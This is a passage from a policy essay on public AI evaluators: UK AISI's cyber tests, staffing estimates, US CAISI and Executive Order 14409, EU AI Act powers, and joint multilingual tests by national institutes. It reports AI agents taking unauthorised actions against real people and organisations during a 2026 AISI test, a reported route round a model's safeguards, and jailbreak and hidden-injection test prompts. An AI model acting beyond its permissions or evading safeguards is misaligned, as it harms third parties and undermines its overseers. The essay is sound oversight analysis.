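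There is no public evidence that this evaluation changed Anthropic's conduct, though AISI may have influenced the company in private. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Anthropic had launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced the model.

The evaluation was also useful because AISI had no motive to advertise the model. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, and calling its model too powerful to sell also promoted it. Then, at the end of April, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On AISI's hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance. Yet OpenAI launched its model and Anthropic held its own back. Different safeguards might justify the two decisions, but outsiders would have had much less reason to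 question them without a common test.

### Zero Energy: a harder network

After Mythos Preview, AISI needed harder targets. The hardest it has built so far is Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI did not deliberately leave a way into the network, which has three separately administered parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for intruders.

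A model starts on a computer that can reach the network, but without a login for it. The only instruction AISI gave the models was to recover the administrator's password for the research systems, in the scrambled form that Windows stores.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) counts 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was stopped by an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours at $429. Along the way, both models did original security research, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools.

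Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not tell us what a customer could do with the public versions.
- No person or AI system responded to alarms.
- AISI had to disable a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
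- A wrongly configured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. That makes the result harder to apply to them, and it's not obvious whether it overstates or understates what the models could do against a real company. Other choices may have made the models look weaker than they are. The models worked alone, and Zorz notes that AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve their results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

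OpenAI, whose models AISI tested, had already reached a similar view. While GPT-6 Astra was still in preparation, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then strengthened the safeguards and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra before AISI published its report, so the report can't have caused these measures, although AISI may have shared earlier findings privately. The report is also too recent to have had much visible effect.

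It did give outsiders evidence for a judgement they would otherwise have had to take from OpenAI. It also prompted advice from another part of government. The NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, Zorz reports. An institute's connection to government is most useful here, because a developer can make its own model safer but has no general responsibility for the security of everyone else's networks.

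### Which tests belong to public bodies?

Three cases from one institute are too few to show how governments in general should divide the work, but other industries have been dividing it for decades. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which Thurnherr and colleagues drew on, compares nine regimes: those for civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, on power grids and among defence contractors. All were American except the one for online platforms, which was European.

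For each industry, Stein and colleagues graded up to seven features as low, medium or high. The four most important make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly third parties could be hurt, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are public concern, market concentration and the rarity of the skills needed. Some of the measures were crude, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and salaries for the rarity of skills.

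Public involvement in oversight, scored from one to three, averaged 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity and 2.43 for aviation, but 1.43 for both accounting and radio devices. It was higher in more critical industries and more concentrated markets. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mostly supervises them. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, depending largely on how serious its risks turn out to be.

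From this, Stein and colleagues derive a division of labour:

| Kind of evaluation | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial tests of critical risks that need grey-box or white-box access | A public body, or experts it appoints |
| Standard benchmarks that need only black-box access | Private evaluators under public oversight |
| Audits of how a company manages risk | Private auditors under public oversight |
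| Most audits of a company's security | Private auditors under public oversight |

AISI's work on GPT-5 fits the first row well because it involved dangerous information, unreleased safeguards and protections that OpenAI had to switch off. A set of multiple-choice biology questions would fit the second row, and running it would waste the time of a government's scarce experts.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in the comparison. They recorded who audits each industry but did not measure whether the audits work. A public body may do most of the auditing in a dangerous industry because it is good at the job, or because politicians wanted someone to blame after an accident. The pattern also comes from only nine cases, so it is more useful as a starting point than as proof.

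### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many staff a public body would need. For each industry, they divided the number of officials who audit it by its revenue, then scaled the result to an AI industry worth $25 billion, their figure for the United States in 2024.

| Industry audited | Public staff who audit it | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
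| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Fewer than 30 |

They conclude that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditors if the risks and the concentration of the market stay high. Given the spread in the table, this is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of tests, since a developer may earn ten times as much from the same number of models.

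The paper's second estimate is based on how much work the tests require. If AI's risks prove critical, expert red-teaming of one model would take between 10 and 100 people for a month, and a deep test of its tendencies and abilities would take as many again. An institute with 100 staff working only on these tests could do both for between six and 60 models a year. AISI has tested more than 30 models in about three years, or roughly ten a year, which is near the bottom of that range, and its staff also do research, build software and advise ministers. AISI is perhaps large enough to examine a few leading models closely, but it is well short of the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues had in mind. The American institute, with a dozen staff in 2024, was even further short.

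### Public testers have accidents too

On 28 July 2026, AISI detected unusual data leaving its systems. It had run a fictional hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

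AISI helped cause the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards to test their full capabilities. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons's summary of AISI's technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI ended the tests, described what had happened in its *Incident Report* and later tightened its security.

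AISI was open about its mistake, but it was much the same mistake the companies had made. Better containment costs money and takes staff away from testing.

### Voluntary access and other objections

AISI receives models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, as Country News points out. A developer can therefore refuse access, or reduce it after an embarrassing report. It can also choose which governments get access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

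Defenders of the arrangement can argue that cooperation often produces more than compulsion would. OpenAI built special test versions for AISI and met its staff every week, and a law ordering it to hand over a model would not by itself have produced either. CEPA credits AISI's recruits from leading laboratories with helping to win the companies' trust, and AISI has recently reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is a good record with companies that wanted the help, but it is weak evidence of how a company with something to hide would behave. Stein and colleagues recommend that regulators guarantee access for public bodies.

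AISI also cannot stop a release, even if it finds a serious flaw and tells the developer. There is a case for this limit, since a tester that could halt a product worth billions would face lawsuits and lobbying over every result, and companies would have more reason to hide things from it. Separating testing from enforcement lets the scientists concentrate on getting accurate results. But the separation only protects the public if somebody else can act on their findings. In the three cases here, the companies decided what to do about their own models.

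Critics also worry about people who move between laboratories and institutes. AISI recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, is now founding an AI company. A tester who hopes for a job at a laboratory may hesitate to offend it, and one who has just left may share its assumptions about which risks matter. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the first institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. However, an institute that refused to hire from laboratories would rule out many of the people who know how to test these models. AISI doesn't seem to have been especially gentle in its published findings, since it reported major gaps in every leading model. It would be harder to detect a question that nobody at the institute thought to ask. Waiting periods and published interests,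 which Brundage and colleagues recommend for private auditors, would make sense for institutes too.

A related criticism is that the institutes cover too little. Because they focus on advanced AI and national security, they can leave out problems such as bias. Araujo and colleagues also describe worries that the institutes duplicate the work of existing standards bodies. CEPA sees a need for specialists such as METR and Apollo Research alongside AISI, because different risks call for different skills. This is a good argument against relying on one institute for everything, though a body of about 100 people would probably do its main job worse if it tried to cover every harm AI can cause.

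Most countries have nothing like AISI, and this is the objection AISI can do least about. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such bodies in 2024. CEPA now lists 14, counting the European Union as one, and many of the bodies are newer and less experienced than AISI. A small state could hardly afford £66 million a year, and it would gain little by repeating the same tests. It can read AISI's reports and use its testing software, Inspect, for free. But Inspect is of limited use to the state before a release if no developer will give it a model to test.

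## How far does an evaluator depend on the government behind it?

A country that relies on another country's test results also relies on that country's government to keep funding the testers and let them publish. In 2023 the American institute looked much like Britain's. By the end of 2026 the administration had renamed it twice, and the institute had lost two directors in a year and largely stopped publishing its findings. The European Union, by contrast, gave its AI Office legal power over developers before the Office had many people who could test a model.

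### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the work stayed the same, although his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents the change as a break with the past. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

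Lutnick also gave CAISI the job of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". This fits poorly with testing, because a body that defends American AI abroad has some reason to want American models to do well. There is no public evidence that this has affected a result, but the role weakens the independence that is a national institute's main advantage over a company.

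At first CAISI's role grew. It led a taskforce on national security testing whose members included experts from the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

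But no law sets out what CAISI must do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that even a budget as large as the British institute's might not give it the authority to do its job. Its budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new head, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that many people attributed his removal to the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

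### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process for finding out which models are unusually good at hacking. If the company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier, chose to take part, it would go roughly like this:

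1. **The benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. They consult White House advisers and the head of NIST.
2. **The threshold.** The same process sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials.
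3. **The check.** Heron's developer asks the government whether Heron is covered, possibly while the model is still in development.
4. **Government access.** If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing Heron to other "trusted partners".
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose the organisations that get Heron early, so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

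The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. They are also a maximum, so a developer could offer less. An earlier draft reportedly had 90. Every step is voluntary, and the order explicitly bars reading this part as authority for a compulsory licence.

The order doesn't mention CAISI, even though CAISI was already testing models before release. Instead it puts an intelligence agency, the NSA, in charge of evaluating commercial AI. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls this a significant institutional choice. The NSA may have even more influence in practice than the order gives it, because CISA, one of its two partners, is struggling. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third.

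The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps. A major developer could refuse to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find a problem. The order also provides no new money. The subject is also narrow, so Heron could go through all five steps without anyone asking whether it helps people make pathogens or deceives its users.

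### What the public can no longer see

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, CAISI was still expected to test models and share results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

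Despite the pause, CAISI and the British institute published a joint preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under Trump's own AI Action Plan it was supposed to study them and publish as appropriate. By November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

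The new testing framework is also hidden. A White House official said it was finished by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages that month, which Marcus (2026) described as a very partial disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

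There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer could train its next model on published test questions, making the scores meaningless. An attacker might use detailed results to choose a model and decide what to ask it. The NSA may also know of real attack methods that it can't put in a public test without revealing how it learned of them. The Republican senator Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement because of the agency's expertise and the risk that foreign states will steal or sabotage American models. But in the same letter, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, since other researchers and companies build on it.

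The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and detailed results, and much weaker for the rules. An exam board can publish its marking criteria without publishing next year's paper. The exact threshold might also need some protection, because a developer could aim just below it, but that is a weak reason to keep the public from reading the procedure or learning how to challenge a decision.

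The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, makes a related objection in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It reads the order as letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. An error in the benchmark would then affect every decision based on it. The group also notes that the order gives no public criteria for trusted partners, so a water company that is refused early access to a model can't tell whether it failed a test or lacked political connections.

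Its remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take some time and money, but it looks like a clear improvement on having no second opinion. The centres would not be fully independent, though, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They might find it harder to contradict the NSA than to contradict OpenAI.

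CAISI has moved closer to the president. After Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that three of its senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people told ABC News that this proximity could bring the centre more attention and money, but critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, since an evaluator can gain influence over policy while losing the freedom to publish its findings.

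### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

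The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export-control powers of its kind. The action did not legally contradict the executive order, because the disclaimer applied only to the testing process and left agencies' other powers unchanged. But it would have surprised a developer that had read the order as a promise of voluntary cooperation.

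Most of what the public knows about the reason comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details. It understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which this method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could discover them too. The company had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't share. But outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account against the government's, because the government had published no assessment of its own.

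The cut-off also shows that a completed evaluation may do little to protect a developer. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. New evidence can justify a new decision, but it is unclear whether the government's own testers had any part in this one. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

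Commerce allowed a group of approved partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not keep these commitments. Ropes & Gray had warned that companies could come to be expected to follow the order's voluntary arrangements. Within a month this had happened to Anthropic, though through Commerce's controls rather than the order.

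In August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration which officials decide, what standards they use, how a company can appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real security concern. But they warned that customers and allies who could lose access to an American model without notice would plan for that, perhaps by switching to Chinese models.

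Foreign governments had some reason to take the warning seriously. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) told parliament that the Netherlands had received no advance notice, and agreed that Europeans had lost access through a purely American decision that they had no say in and could not appeal. No European model was as good as Fable or Mythos. The Dutch government thought the immediate damage was modest because the controls were short-lived and companies had good alternatives. It also thought organisations could often find software flaws without a frontier model, but conceded that a similar decision in future might do more harm.

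Dependence on the US government affects testing as well as business. A ban on access by any foreign national, read literally, would cover staff of the British institute who had tested Fable a few weeks earlier. A foreign institute may lose its access because of a letter from the US government, even if it has excellent scientists and a good relationship with the developer.

### Three bills that would put evaluation into law

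Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress that would give American evaluation a firmer legal basis. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, who also signed the August letter, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. None has become law. An act of Congress would make it harder for a president to sideline the evaluator, but it couldn't guarantee a good director or a sufficient budget.

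### What the EU can demand

European legislators have written their evaluator's powers into law. The AI Act sets duties for every general-purpose AI model, such as keeping technical documentation, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in this category, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation.

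The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and then assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does most of the testing itself, as in California, but a public body can ask for the evidence and check it.

That body is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Act gives the Commission and the Office four main powers:

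| Power | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information (Article 91) | Require documents and other information from the developer | The request must serve to check compliance |
| Evaluate (Article 92) | Test the model through an interface or by other means, including access to source code | The information so far is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
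| Require action (Article 93) | Ask for safeguards, or for the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €900 million, and refusing to let the Office evaluate a model is itself an offence. The British institute has no comparable power. The process is also more predictable than the American export directive, because the grounds are public and a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

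The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the general duties into more specific steps. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a framework with risk thresholds, gives the AI Office a report on each new model, and usually brings in independent external evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

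The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

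For the first year, companies had duties but faced no fines. During that year, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got far less time than is appropriate under the Code. This suggests that signing a code may not change a release schedule very much when nobody can enforce the code, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the rules, since the company also ran its own tests.

By early December 2026, no fine on a developer under these powers had become public, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening formal proceedings in December 2023. The AI Office may also have asked for information in private, and developers may have answered more carefully because they knew it could require them to answer.

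### Has legal power brought technical capacity?

So far, the EU's AI Office seems to have gained only a little technical expertise. The Commission said in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff, but this included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the Office has many duties besides testing frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that it was still recruiting engineers in 2026. The Office can make little use of a right to inspect source code without staff who know what to look for.

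The clearest comparison is the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let the British institute, but not the AI Office, evaluate in April 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun, but those powers might not have helped much anyway. The Act's duties mainly concern models that a developer places on the EU market, so a company that keeps a model to itself or shares it with a few American partners may owe the Office far less. A dangerous model kept off the EU market can still harm Europeans, for instance if someone abroad uses it to attack a hospital network.

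American law could also stop the AI Office from testing a model. If the US government again barred foreigners from accessing a model, the threat of a fine from the Office would hardly persuade the developer to break the export control. The developer would probably withdraw the model from Europe instead.

Legal power can still help to build capacity. Developers have to produce evidence in a form that the Office can examine, which saves it from repeating every test. The Act also lets the Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with AI safety, including tests of dangerous capabilities. Buying expertise is faster than building an institute, but the Office still needs enough skilled staff to choose good contractors, notice a badly designed test and defend a decision against a company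 that knows the model far better. Many of the most experienced government testers work in London, outside the EU, and the Office can't order them to help.

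## Can a network of national institutes do the work of an international body?

The EU's AI Office and British testers already work together voluntarily, though the Office can't order the British to help. Both belong to the international network, whose ten public bodies compare their methods and sometimes test models together. The members have learned a lot about why testers get different results, but they have not yet jointly judged whether any frontier model is safe to release.

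### Ten members and no treaty

The network began with a statement of intent that governments signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the statement set no specific goals. It only gave examples of possible cooperation, such as coordinating research and developing tests together. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

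Shortly before that meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the network as a gathering of different entities rather than an entity itself. The network had no secretariat, no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and no way to make anyone comply. No treaty binds the members, so any of them can stop taking part.

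In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego and renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain leads the drafting of shared guidance but has no authority over the other members. The new name omits "safety", and the members now concentrate on the science of measuring what models can do, leaving each government to decide how dangerous an ability must be before someone has to act.

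### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests. All three were mainly experiments on the testing process, so the members chose models and tasks that would reveal differences between testers.

| Results published | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
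| February 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia, France, South Korea | Two models in the fraud and data tests, two others in the hacking tests | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |

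In the November 2024 pilot, teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model on school maths problems that leading models could already solve almost perfectly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives Singapore's first score as 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that the scores differed because their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways and because they had allowed the model different amounts of space for its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

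The institutes could not fix the gap in their reading test scores, because it came from different instructions and not from a mistake. The Americans spent extra time improving their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. With simpler instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do for a determined user, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user would see. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the other two.

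**Harmful requests in ten languages.** For the test published in February 2025, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, including attempts to get round the models' safeguards and requests for help with crimes. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers checked its verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge disagreed with the humans more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, a language of southern India. Usually, the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI judge had accepted the answer because of the warning.

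Human judges at different institutes can follow the same instructions and still disagree about what counts as harm, because their countries' laws differ. The Canadian team found that one prompt, meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, involved a poem by T. S. Eliot, whose copyright in Canada expired in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

In July 2025 the network's members tested two models as AI agents, giving them 156 tasks in each language, some malicious and some innocent but risky. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or being unable to complete it.

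A model could also look safe because it was incompetent. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent read during an innocent task, both models resisted better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A tester who reported only the pass rate would have given the impression that the models were safer in Farsi.

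The hacking tests revealed more ordinary problems. Searches of the logs found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no extra successes, although stronger models might have made better use of it. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the Office was one of three members that ran these tests. So a year before its enforcement powers began, the Office already had some staff who could test a model.

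These lessons were useful, and several would have been hard for one institute to learn alone, but the members shared the work unevenly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's part in the three tests and found that the institutes leading a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any of the three tests.

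Having one team run everything on the same system is efficient, but it leaves Kenya and Canada dependent on the leaders. The reports don't show whether either country wanted a different role. In July 2025 the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was the member best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but it had little control over the tools. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. They found no further joint test published by October 2026.

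### What the members have agreed

At San Diego the members turned some of these lessons into general principles, which they published in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before designing it;
- describe the method well enough for others to repeat it;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, since finding a model's best performance is different from measuring ordinary use;
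- check the quality of the work, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- explain the main findings in language that non-specialists can understand;
- state how uncertain the results are and how far they apply outside the test;
- consider how a model behaves in other languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to any of this, but harder questions remained open. Members and companies had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, what to test first when money is short, or how much evaluators should publish. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report should be, and had no established method for testing a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone.

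Five months later, the members completed their first detailed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. An evaluator who follows it would work roughly like this:

1. Write down why the test is necessary and exactly what ability it should measure.
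2. Look for existing tests of that ability. Reject any that are too easy or too hard to separate the models, and consider whether the questions may have been in a model's training data.
3. Divide the questions into three separate sets. Use a handful to explore, typically 70–80% to adjust the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.
4. Try a small run first. Mark every model by the same criteria and, if an AI model does the marking, compare a sample of its marks with human ones.
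5. Keep complete logs, and read transcripts for faults, cheating and signs that the model knew it was in a test.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty, and investigate any large difference from the developer's own score.

The third step stops evaluators from adjusting their instructions until they happen to suit the questions used for the final score. The guidance describes such adjustment as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to find out what a model can do.

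A new evaluator in a small country could start using this advice immediately. But it leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of a model's tendencies, studies of how much AI helps people do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. The guidance would not have covered the test of Heron, the invented model from earlier, because Heron acted as an agent. It also would not have helped settle whether three successes in 20 attempts were too many. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to work on agents next.

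### Why results are harder to share than methods

Suppose the British institute tests Heron before its release and finds the danger. Nine other members would like to know, but the institute has at least three reasons not to tell them.

The company lent its model voluntarily and might refuse access next time if the findings reached a competitor. The test also drew on intelligence about real attacks, which Britain may share with a few allies but not with all nine members. And if a description of how the testers brought out the model's hacking ability leaked, it would save an attacker the same work.

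Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that an institute first ask whether the information might include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole network. If either is a clear yes, it withholds the information for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally. It decides uncertain cases one by one.

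| Who should receive it | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| The whole network | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Depends on the case | Early research, forecasts of risks and abilities, detailed test methods, results shared after a model's release |
| Trusted allies at most | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

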